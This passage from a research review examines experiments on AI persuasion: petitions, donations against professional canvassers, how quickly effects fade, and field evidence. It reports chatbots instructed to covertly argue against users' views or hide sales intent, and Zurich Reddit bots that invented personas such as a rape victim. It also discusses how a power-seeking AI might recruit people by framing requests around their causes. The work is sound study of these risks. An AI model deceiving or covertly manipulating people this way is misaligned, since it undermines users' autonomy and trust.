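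A different pair of correlations is better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In September, the versions that participants said had taught them the most also changed attitudes the most (r = 0.87), but they did not get more signatures (r = −0.15). The same formula gives intervals of 0.64 to 0.96 and −0.61 to 0.39, which do not overlap. The March correlations were similar (0.85 and −0.16). What people say they learned is only a rough measure of the information they received, since someone who has changed their mind may feel they learned more.

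The comparison is also between versions of the AI, not individuals. It shows that the version that changes attitudes most might not be the best at getting people to act, but people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign.

The team's explanation is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who did not already strongly support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Political scientists call the second process mobilization, which means getting existing supporters to act. Supporters may not need more reasons to agree, but a plan or a direct request can still lead them to act. People already near the top of a rating scale have little room to report more support, but the researchers checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the pattern. The split by prior support was exploratory,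 so it deserves less weight than the comparison of prompts.

### Claude against professional fundraisers

If attitudes and actions respond to different things, AI's lead over expert humans in arguments about policy might not extend to action. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether it does in the last of their four experiments by having Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. They worked for the same pay and prizes as the canvassers in the policy contests.

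Each of the 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after a text conversation. Claude or a canvasser tried to persuade 2,547 of them, typically for ten minutes, and the other 341 had a control conversation. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, one of the strategies from the petition experiments.

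Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p over the control group (interval 16.6p to 26.0p), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p), a difference of 14.7p per person (11.3p to 18.1p). Over a thousand conversations, Claude would bring in an extra £213 and the canvassers an extra £66.

Most of the gap came from larger gifts. Claude persuaded 6 more people in every hundred to donate than the canvassers did. Even if each of them had given the full £1, they would have added only 6p to the average. The other 8.7p or more must have come from larger gifts, and donors did give 12.9p more on average after talking with Claude than with a canvasser.

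Claude's effect on donations was about three times that of the canvassers, while AI's effect on policy opinions had been less than twice theirs. This does not show that AI has a larger advantage when it asks for action, because the estimate of the canvassers' effect is imprecise, so the ratio could be much smaller or larger, and the donation experiment used only the most persuasive model from the earlier contests. The experiment also used a single prompt, so it does not show whether facts about a donation's impact worked better than another approach.

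People rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven kinds of influence the team asked about. The largest differences were in helping them plan how to act (15.0 points on a 100-point scale) and leading them towards a commitment (12.6). The difference was 10.3 points for information about impact, which the prompt had asked for. The team cautions that people who felt convinced may simply have rated everything about their partner more highly.

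The experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude would raise more money for a charity in practice. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £23, far more than the maximum donation of £1. The AppcoUK canvassers had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors over their years of work for the charity, or about £36.50 per donor. Persuading someone to give that much of their own money may require different skills from persuading them to share a bonus they have just received.

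### Written appeals

AI had a much smaller advantage in written appeals. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,300 Americans in total. Each person saw six short social media posts for cancer charities, three by GPT-4.5 and three by humans, and could divide a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, the human writers were students and researchers trained in behavioural science. The average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second, the human writers were 164 ordinary Americans competing for a $10 prize, and the figures were 13.3% for AI and 10.5% for humans.

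Both differences were statistically significant but small, at 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post, and they were in the same direction as in the canvasser experiment. The posts were at most 280 characters long and readers could not reply, so the AI could not give much information or answer objections. Readers also saw all six appeals together, so the charities were partly competing for the same few cents.

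AI can also redirect money between charities. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A conversation with an AI that argued for the malaria charity raised donations to it by 45.9% compared with a control conversation, and a static AI message raised them by 28.7%. The extra money all came from people's favourite charities, so the experiment does not show that AI made anyone more generous.

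These gains may depend on people not knowing that an AI is involved. Niu, Wang and colleagues found in *AI helps until you say it does* that fundraising letters by AI and by humans raised donations by similar amounts, but the effect disappeared when readers learned that AI had written or edited the letter. Claude's lead over the canvassers might therefore have been smaller if people had known they were talking to an AI.

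Text that people find persuasive can also fail to produce action outside an experiment. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied the petition website Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool ten weeks before users in Australia. The team compared changes in petitions from the first three countries with changes in Australian petitions over the same period. The tool made petitions about 55 words longer, and raters found petitions written with access to it more persuasive. But the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (interval 1.55 to 7.74), from roughly 28%.

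The study does not establish why. The petitions became more alike, which may have made each one easier to ignore. The number of signatures also depends on how many people see a petition. The AI helped write the text but did not talk to potential signers, so the result does not contradict the petition experiments. It shows, though, that persuasiveness ratings can be a poor guide to how many people sign.

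### How much the acts cost

The experiments asked little of participants. Signers gave a name and an email address, and donors gave up small sums that the researchers had promised them. Both acts were legal and widely approved of, since few people would object to a petition to protect trees or a gift to Save the Children. Participants acted in private within minutes of the conversation, and they didn't have to explain themselves to a colleague or wait a day and reconsider.

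An AI that wanted help taking power might ask someone to leak a password, approve an unsafe system or join a risky protest. That person could lose their job or freedom, and some of these acts would require them to keep helping for months. Both research teams say their results may not extend to higher stakes.

It is also unclear whether the AI's success in mobilizing supporters would extend to such requests. Few people want an AI to take power, so an AI that was open about this aim would have few supporters to mobilize. It could instead present the request as a way to advance a cause the person already cares about, such as preventing a war. The petition experiments offer a limited precedent for this, because the models hid their intent to persuade but the petitions were genuine.

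A persuader could also start with a small request and gradually ask for more. The strategy of growing commitments is similar, but it took people through a series of statements in one seven-minute conversation that ended with a signature. None of these experiments tested whether someone who had signed a petition or given away a few pence would later agree to do something dangerous.

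## How long the effects last

People in the petition and donation experiments acted within minutes of the conversation. But a campaign that needs votes next month, or an AI that needs someone's help for a year, depends on a lasting change. Several teams have therefore asked their participants the same questions again days or months later.

### The expert contests after five to ten months

The longest follow-up so far comes from the contests between AI and expert humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited all the persuadees to a new survey. In the three studies of policy opinions, 2,782 of 4,055 people replied. People in the first two studies had talked with their persuader about ten months earlier, and those in the canvasser study about five months earlier.

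Right after the conversation, AI had moved opinion 12.9 points more than the control conversation. By September, this effect had shrunk to 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4).

The effect on giving faded too. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to donate to Save the Children. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. Claude's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7p to 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, so a lasting lead of up to about a third of the original is still possible. The original donations had already been made, so fading matters less to a persuader who needs a single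 act than to one who needs continuing support.

### The other follow-ups

Three smaller sets of results from 2026 differ on how fast effects fade. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) found the fastest loss. The study had 1,104 Democrats chat for five minutes with one of two bots. One played a typical Republican and talked about environmental policy, and the other debated whether cats or dogs are better. Immediately afterwards, people who had talked with the "Republican" rated Republicans 9.75 points more warmly on a 100-point scale than people who had talked with the other bot. A week later, the difference among the 924 who returned was 1.0 point (−0.4 to 2.5). Many of the later ratings were at or near zero, which makes an average a poor summary, so the team also compared people's ranks. By that measure, about 21% of the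 effect remained.

Changes in moral judgments seemed to last much better in a small experiment at the University of Hong Kong. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For four of the acts, a chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For four others, another chatbot discussed non-moral topics. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the acts again.

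The average rating of the acts that the chatbot had tried to excuse was 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 just after it and 6.81 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect had grown. But ratings of the control acts also drifted down, from 5.58 to 5.55 to 5.38. Subtracting that drift gives the same effect on both dates:

immediately: (7.48 − 6.98) − (5.58 − 5.55) = 0.47

after two weeks: (7.48 − 6.81) − (5.58 − 5.38) = 0.47

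The effect lasted but did not grow. This is weak evidence, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings also tend to drift by chance. The team says further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Participants had also changed how severely they would punish the wrongdoers, but that effect was gone after two weeks.

The remaining results concern false beliefs about psychology. Corbett and Tangen randomly assigned 375 people to discuss such a belief with an AI that corrected it, read a textbook-style passage, or have a neutral chat with an AI. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*. On a 100-point scale, belief was 36.6 points lower after the corrective dialogue than after the neutral chat. The gap was 29.6 points after ten days and 20.8 after two months.

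The table collects the follow-ups in order of delay. Effects are in points on a 100-point scale unless the table gives another unit.

| Study | Outcome | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | 9.75 | 1.0 (not significant) | 11%, or 21% by ranks |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments, towards leniency | 2 weeks | 0.47 on a nine-point scale | 0.47 | About 100% |
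| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Policy attitudes | 1 month | About 10 | About 4 | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration attitudes | 5 weeks | 0.363 on a five-point scale | 0.206 | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between Trump and Harris | Over a month | 2 to 3 | About 0.8 | 34% |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | 16.8 | No detectable change | About 100% |
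| Corbett and Tangen, reanalysed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | False beliefs about psychology | 2 months | 36.6 | 20.8 | 57% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, Claude against canvassers | Donations | 4.5 months | 14.7p | 1.4p (not significant) | Not detectable |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI | Policy attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, humans | Policy attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (not significant) | 5% |

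These percentages are less comparable than they look. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used the safest method, counting only people who had talked with GPT-4o and answered both surveys. They found that 36% of the effect lasted for conversations about ten prominent issues, and 42% for conversations about a wider set. They report the share that lasted instead of the effect in points, so the "about 10" is inferred from their finding that conversation was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a static message.

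How much of an effect appears to last can depend on the measure, even within one experiment. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of their chatbot's effect on the average rating of three immigration policies remained after five weeks. Its effect on the share of people who supported one of the three, lower tuition for undocumented immigrants, fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so 38% remained. Part of the gap may come from comparing one question with three. Some people had probably also slipped back from mild agreement to neutral, which removes a supporter but lowers the rating by only one step.

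Lin and colleagues estimated retention by fitting an equation to each person's changes:

follow-up rating − first rating = a + b × (rating after the conversation − first rating) + c × first rating + error

The value of b, 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44), is the share of a person's immediate movement that remained more than a month later. The team chose this method because a small effect that has partly faded is hard to detect by comparing groups, and they ran simulations to show that it recovers the true share. But in the simulations, the conversation caused all the movement between the first two ratings. In practice, some of that movement is noise, and some comes from people thinking the question over themselves.

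A direct comparison of the randomized groups avoids this problem but is much less precise. By that measure, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was not statistically significant. The results for voting intentions were erratic. The effect on choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points at first and 3.0 at the follow-up, while the effect on choosing Trump fell from 2.2 to 0.0. "About a third" is a reasonable estimate for the American election experiment, but the group comparison alone would not have established that any effect lasted.

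### Fast at first, then slow

The simplest model of fading is a steady loss, in which the same share m of the remaining effect survives each month. After t months, the share left is then m to the power t. The one-month results for policy attitudes suggest that m is about 0.39, the midpoint of 36% and 42%. The model predicts:

after 5 months: 0.39⁵ ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%

after 10 months: 0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008, or 0.008%

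If the effect kept shrinking at the rate found in the one-month follow-up, an immediate effect of 12.9 points would fall to about a tenth of a point after five months and a thousandth of a point after ten. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured 1.9 points after ten months, or 14% of the immediate effect. For a steady loss to leave 14% after ten months, 82% of the effect would have to survive each month, about twice the share that remained at the one-month follow-up.

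The numbers fit better if people lose most of the effect early and the rest more slowly. The effect fell to 39% of its initial size in the first month, then to 14% over the next nine months, a loss of only about 11% of the remainder per month.

This calculation combines two studies with different participants, issues and AI models, so the true curve for either one could look different. The 14% is also uncertain, since the interval around the later effect gives a range of 3% to 26%. But even 3% is hundreds of times more than would remain after ten months of steady loss.

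Corbett and Tangen's experiment suggests, within a single study, that the effect fades more slowly over time. After ten days, the AI's advantage over the neutral chat was 81% of its original size. At that rate, 0.81⁶, or 28%, would remain after sixty days, but 57% did. The gap closed by about 0.7 points a day in the first ten days and 0.2 points a day after that. Each of these gaps has a margin of error of about seven points, so the results support a slowdown but don't prove it.

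If 14% of the average shift remains, everyone might have kept a seventh of their original shift, or one person in seven might have kept all of it while the rest went back. The difference matters a lot to a persuader who needs only a few committed people.

### Why some changes last longer

Changes in beliefs about facts seem to last longer than changes in attitudes towards policies. After two months, people had kept more than half of the change in their beliefs about psychology and nearly all of the change in their conspiracy beliefs. After about one month, people had kept between 34% and 57% of the change in their policy attitudes and candidate preferences. This may be because a factual correction explains why a specific piece of evidence was wrong, and people can remember the explanation when the theory comes up again. An attitude towards immigration depends on many considerations, and people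 weigh the arguments from one conversation against all the others.

The effects of the conspiracy dialogues may also have lasted because the AI answered reasons that the participants had given. In most of the policy trials, software assigned the issue, and many people may have hardly thought about it before or since. The effect lasted even for conspiracy theories that participants hadn't discussed with the AI. Among the undiscussed theories that they had believed at the start, the treatment and control groups differed by about 6 points after the conversation and 5.3 points after two months.

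But giving people facts does not guarantee a lasting effect. The AI in the expert contests made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and most of its effect still disappeared. The bot that played a Republican differed from the control bot mainly in what it told people about Republican views, and the resulting warmth was mostly gone within a week. People may remember a fact and still return to their old feelings.

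Costello and colleagues attribute their lasting result to how deeply people thought about the arguments. Psychologists distinguish a "central route" to persuasion, weighing the evidence, from a "peripheral route", responding to superficial cues or emotional appeals. Changes made by the central route tend to last longer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reason that AI's long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of counterarguments than a human's short, slow ones do. If so, AI's effects should fade faster, but AI retained 14% of its effect and the humans only 5%. This comparison is inconclusive because the interval for the humans' later effect also allows retention of up to 26%.

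Other comparisons between formats show little difference in fading. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot retained 57% of its effect after five weeks and the video 56%, although typing replies to a chatbot presumably takes more thought than watching a video. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the version of the study in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* also found no difference between them at five weeks. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, false beliefs rebounded by similar amounts after the AI dialogue (6.0 points) and the textbook passage (4.5 points). The dialogue's advantage over the passage was 9.8 points at first and 8.2 points two months later.

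Everyday exposure to a topic can also undo a conversation's effect. Lira Luttges and colleagues expected their effect to fade because people form their feelings about the other party over years and the media presumably reinforce them every day. They note that in earlier research, the effects of a single conversation between human partisans faded within three months. Few people encounter arguments about an imaginary manager's promotion decisions or a textbook error in psychology, so little in daily life reverses those effects. This explanation fits most of the results in the table, but nobody has randomly varied how often people encounter a topic after the conversation. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, however, over half of the chatbot's effect on the average immigration rating remained after five weeks, even though immigration is often in the news.

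### Dropout and repeated questions

Some of the differences may come from how researchers measured the effects. In most of these surveys, 14% to 34% of participants did not return. If people who changed their minds were more willing to return, the effects would seem to last longer than they did.

A cautious way to handle dropout is to assume that everyone who left went back to their original view. Retention in the American election experiment then falls from 34% to 25%, and the effect of the conspiracy dialogues after two months falls to 12.7 points, about three quarters of the original 16.8. The expert contests lost 31% of their persuadees, so the same assumption would cut AI's remaining 1.9 points to roughly 1.3. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not report that calculation, but they found that similar shares returned from the AI and human conditions, and AI's lead remained when they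 adjusted for unequal dropout.

An effect can seem to fade partly because the control group changes. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, the corrective dialogue's advantage over the neutral chat shrank by 15.8 points in two months. Of these, 6.0 points came from people returning to the false belief after the AI had corrected it. The other 9.8 came from the control group, whose members came to believe the claim less without anyone correcting it.

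Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that part of this decline is regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked the claim each person believed most strongly. Answering the question several times might also have led people to doubt the claim or look it up. The control group also lost more people than the others, with 80% returning at two months compared with 88% of those who had the corrective dialogue. Depending on what the missing people believed, the change in the control group could account for as little as 39% of the narrowing gap, instead of 62%.

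The 57% retention figure is still the right measure of how much difference the dialogue made after two months, but it does not mean that people had forgotten 43% of what the AI told them. A trial without a control group at the follow-up could not separate forgetting from drift.

### Were the volunteers only being polite?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that lasting effects are hard to explain by careless answering or by volunteers politely saying what they think researchers want to hear. Someone who moves a slider out of politeness has little reason to move it to the same place ten months later, when they have probably forgotten their earlier answer and which side their partner took. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained reflect real changes of opinion, and it is stronger for the conspiracy dialogues, where nearly all of the effect remained after two months.

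The follow-up is much weaker evidence about the 11 points that disappeared. They could reflect real persuasion that faded or agreement that people reported out of politeness, and a follow-up can't distinguish the two. The effect that lasted is therefore a minimum estimate of the real effect. Politeness is less likely to explain AI's lead over human persuaders, because people in both groups had heard a stranger argue for one side and had the same reason to be polite.

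### One conversation or many

Most of these follow-ups measured the remaining effect of a single conversation, but people who use AI assistants may talk with them every day. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Kalla's eight-week trial exposed people to persuasion repeatedly, but it measured the effect of continuing exposure, not how that effect faded afterward.

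No study has yet tested repeated persuasive conversations over many months. Suppose a person had one every month, and each effect faded as quickly as in the combined curve above. If each conversation moved them by the full 12.9 points, the remaining effects would add up to about 45 points after eleven conversations. If each new conversation only restored what had faded since the last, the person would never be more than 12.9 points from where they started. The second outcome seems more likely, since an AI would soon run out of new arguments and people might tire of hearing them.

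## AI persuasion outside the survey

Researchers paid most of the people in the trials so far to read something or hold a conversation. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get someone's attention. Exposure means that the intended audience receives a message and attends to it at all, and it limits how far anyone can move a whole population:

average effect = share of people exposed × effect on the people exposed

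In a survey experiment the first factor, exposure, is close to 100%, a condition that *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* calls "enforced exposure". Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. A few studies and recent political campaigns give a rough idea of how large both factors are in ordinary life.

### A forum that keeps score

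On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has about 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025), people post an opinion for others to argue against. When a reply changes the poster's view or seriously challenges it, the poster awards its writer a "delta". This gives researchers a large archive of arguments in which the posters have marked the ones that worked.

OpenAI used the forum to compare its models' persuasiveness with people's. According to its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, the company collected human replies from the forum, had a model write replies to the same kind of post, and asked human raters to score how persuasive each reply was. The model's result is the probability that a randomly chosen reply of its own scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 50% would mean that the model writes about as persuasively as forum users do. In the January 2025 system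 card for o3-mini, OpenAI put that model, o1 and GPT-4o between 80% and 90%, and treated 95% as the threshold for clearly superhuman performance.

Only the human replies in this test came from real life, and ratings of how convincing a text seems do not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Unpaid users wrote those replies, and some of them probably spent a minute on the task. The result shows that by early 2025 the models wrote better arguments than the typical forum user, a much lower standard than the champion debaters of the later contests.

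### The Zurich bots

Researchers at the University of Zurich had a model reply to real posts without the posters' knowledge. Over roughly four months in late 2024 and early 2025, their bots posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is one delta for every 13 comments.

The team summarized its results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The team tested three versions of the bot, which differed in the information the model had.

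| Who replied | What the model had | Share that earned a delta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic bot | The post itself | 17% |
| Personalized bot | The post, plus guesses about the poster | 18% |
| "Community aligned" bot | Training on replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | | About 3% |

These rates are higher than 7.7%, presumably because the team counted discussions instead of comments and left some out. A second model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history. Using these guesses raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, which fits the small benefit of personal data in the survey experiments. The bot that had learned from successful replies did worst. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had also found that imitating successful conversations added almost nothing.

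The draft's main claim was that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as people. The comparison with people is the weakest part of this claim, because the team had no control group of people who replied to randomly chosen posts and tried as hard as the bots did. The team instead compared the bots with ordinary forum users, some of whom comment only to add a detail or make a joke, which lowers the human average. If only a third of human comments were serious attempts to persuade, and these won all the deltas, their success rate would be 9%, the same as the weakest bot's. Other differences could favour the humans, since people can choose posts whose writers already seem to be wavering.

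The bots also had an advantage over an honest person, because they could claim experiences they never had. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces one of the team's prompts, which forbade lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to make up a persona and describe past experiences. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that the bots posed as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, and someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines the persuasive tactics in the archive of the bots' comments, including claims of identity and signals of authority. A poster who changed their mind after reading a victim's account was responding partly to false testimony, so the delta rates do not measure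 the quality of the arguments alone.

In April 2025, the forum's moderators told its users about the experiment in an announcement that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *META* (2025). The researchers had told the moderators only after the bots had finished. Ho reports that Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The researchers had argued that the test would be realistic only if people did not know about it. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on people who had not consented.

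The university at first defended the project, saying it yielded important insights and that the risks, including trauma, were minimal. It stood by its ethics approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). After the protests the team decided not to publish, so the draft was never peer reviewed, and outsiders have had to judge the result from a short summary.

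Both sides of the dispute were partly right about the science. OpenAI's method harmed nobody, but it could not record whether anyone changed their mind. The Zurich experiment did record this, but it deceived people who had come to talk with other people. Its audience was also very unusual. People on ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so the exposure problem hardly arises, and the delta rates are little guide to what bots could do on a forum where nobody has asked for arguments.

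### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

In November 2026, Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, published the strongest test so far of persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot instructed to secretly argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without that instruction. The third used the same chatbot as the second, and afterwards had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

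| Group, compared with the ordinary chatbot | Shift in attitudes | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

A single open conversation therefore had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. It worked about as well as the open conversations in earlier survey experiments, so these participants could be persuaded and the questions could detect it. If neither kind of persuasion had worked, one might suspect that the participants had unusually firm views or that the questions were too crude to detect a change.

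The effect of the hidden persuasion may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and everyone answered the final survey, each had about 1,050 people, and the standard error of a difference between two groups would be √(1/1,050 + 1/1,050), or 0.044 standard deviations. That gives an interval from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow it, perhaps to between −0.03 and 0.10. Even the top of the wider interval is a third of the effect of the open conversation, so the trial is good evidence that this kind of hidden persuasion is much weaker than open conversation.

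Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The 0.034 is the right comparison for a persuader who wants to move a whole population, because it is an average over everybody who had the biased chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. A government that secretly biased a popular assistant would also have many such users.

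The average is less useful for judging how strongly the chatbot affected the people who raised the topic. If the chatbot had no effect on anyone else, its effect on those people is the average divided by the share of people who raised the topic.

| Share of users who raised the topic | Effect on those users |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.034 standard deviations |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

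If only one user in ten ever discussed the policy, hidden persuasion would have been about as effective on those users as an open conversation. The same average would mean that hidden persuasion barely works if everyone discussed the policy several times. Most people use chatbots for writing, homework and practical questions, so one economic policy may seldom come up.

A chatbot could also bring up the policy without being asked about it, for example when someone asked about their rent or taxes. That would expose a larger share of people, though users might find it odd or annoying, and the attempt would be easier to notice. The trial tested only one passive method on one issue for eight weeks, so it doesn't show what a more active persuader could do.

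Hiding its aim can make an AI less persuasive, even when people are certain to encounter its pitch. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to get shoppers to choose sponsored products. When the products carried a "Sponsored" label and participants knew that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, 40.7% chose one. All the participants were shopping, so people who never raised the subject can't explain the difference of about 15 points. A persuader that has to avoid being noticed probably has to leave out its most direct arguments.

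But hidden persuasion worked well in the study by Sabour and colleagues, where people asked GPT-4o for advice on a decision they had little other information about. Kalla's participants already held a view on the policy and had not necessarily asked for help with it. A hidden aim may therefore be more dangerous in an adviser than in an assistant that makes occasional political remarks.

Part of the tenfold gap between the open and hidden effects in Kalla's trial could come from comparing a fresh change of opinion with an older one. Some of the hidden persuasion would have happened weeks before people gave their answers and partly worn off. If the effect of the open conversation faded as it did in the expert contests, only 14% of its 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.05, would be left after some months, which is close to the hidden effect. Politeness may also have inflated the answers in the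 open condition, but hardly those in the hidden one, where participants had no cue to which view the AI was promoting.

If the small average effect of one percentage point is real, a biased assistant with a million users would still change the answers of 10,000 of them in eight weeks. That number is too uncertain to rely on, because groups of 1,050 give a margin of error of about four points on a yes-or-no question. The true number could be anywhere from zero to 50,000.

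### Campaigns and propaganda

By late 2026, campaigns and governments had made serious use of AI for persuasion, and their results are evidence from outside experiments about whether it works. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that these results show very little sign that it does. Tadepalli reasons that if AI is more persuasive than the best humans, and every campaign and intelligence agency can buy it, its effects should be visible by now.

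Tadepalli first looks at the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, and Republicans did about 90% of that spending. Republicans lost badly, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if AI advertising had been changing minds, the side that bought most of it should have done better than its polls.

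Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters, which is closer to the experiments because voters can reply. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a strongly Republican seat in West Virginia, used such a chatbot. Parsi, though "personally pretty against AI," hoped the tool would help people feel heard, CBS News reported. According to its article *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for dealing with voters, and the model can then hold thousands of conversations a day. It records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds.

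One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. In text messaging, an hour may mean a handful of replies with long gaps between them. The Meta advertisement that Chen and colleagues ran for their chatbot had drawn similarly few people.

Tadepalli's other main example is covert foreign propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations in which groups in countries such as Russia, China and Iran used ChatGPT to write posts and comments under false identities. In the first report, OpenAI rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. The scale runs from 1, where posts stay within one community on one platform, to 6, where the campaign provokes a policy response or some other concrete action. The middle steps cover spread across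 several platforms and into the mainstream media. None of the five scored above 2. Many operations got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

This fits the equation at the start of the section. AI-written propaganda can change the views of people who read it, as Goldstein and colleagues found with GPT-3. The operations in OpenAI's report produced text that could persuade people, but almost nobody read it.

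### Testing the argument from missing effects

The absence of visible effects is evidence against AI persuasion only if the effects would have been visible. This is doubtful for elections, which have no control group, so nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the AI advertisements. They might have lost by more, or they might have spent the money on ordinary advertisements and done equally well. Parties also spend more where they expect to struggle, which can make spending look useless or even harmful.

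The polls do not supply the missing comparison, because pollsters interview people who have already seen weeks or months of advertising, and their answers already reflect any effect it has had. Only a change after the last interviews would appear as polling error, and other causes of error, such as a wrong guess about who will vote, could easily hide it.

Chen and colleagues estimated that YouTube advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. By a rough calculation, $187 million would win about 1.9 million votes at that price. If Republicans spent 90% of the money and Democrats the rest, Republicans would gain a net of about 1.5 million votes, a little over 1% of the roughly 110 million cast in a midterm election. The polls were off by four points in the opposite direction that year, so nobody could see a gain of that size in the results. An effect of ten points across the whole electorate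 would be much harder to miss, so the midterms are fair evidence against one that large.

AI-made advertisements also differ from what the experiments measured. Many are ordinary short videos that a campaign produced more cheaply, and people can't argue with them. Their failure would be little evidence about a model that answers objections for ten minutes. The text-message campaigns are the better comparison, and the 1.7% response rate is the most informative number in Tadepalli's essay because it measures exposure directly.

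The propaganda reports have a different weakness, because OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and its list would omit any that succeeded unnoticed. Subtle operations may be harder to detect than clumsy ones, though one that reached millions of people would be hard to hide from journalists and researchers as well as OpenAI. The ratings that Tadepalli cites also come from May 2024, when the models were much weaker. Tadepalli's remaining evidence is an impression. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody measured whether they did.

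Tadepalli attributes the gap between experiments and real life to the experimental conditions. Volunteers give the AI their attention, probably hold their views loosely, and treat it as a trusted source, while a real canvasser has to stop someone from closing the door. This explanation is convincing. The missing effects in real life are therefore weak evidence that AI argues badly and better evidence that good arguments alone do not reach many people, which was already true of human campaigners.

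Whether this counts as a limit on AI's ability depends on how broadly one defines persuasion. Some people are much better than others at getting a stranger to reply, and a model that wrote a better first text message might double the response rate. Tadepalli treats the gap as a sign that progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to vaguer ones. But part of the obstacle is that people receive many messages and have limited time, which better writing would not change.

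### What happens to a million text messages

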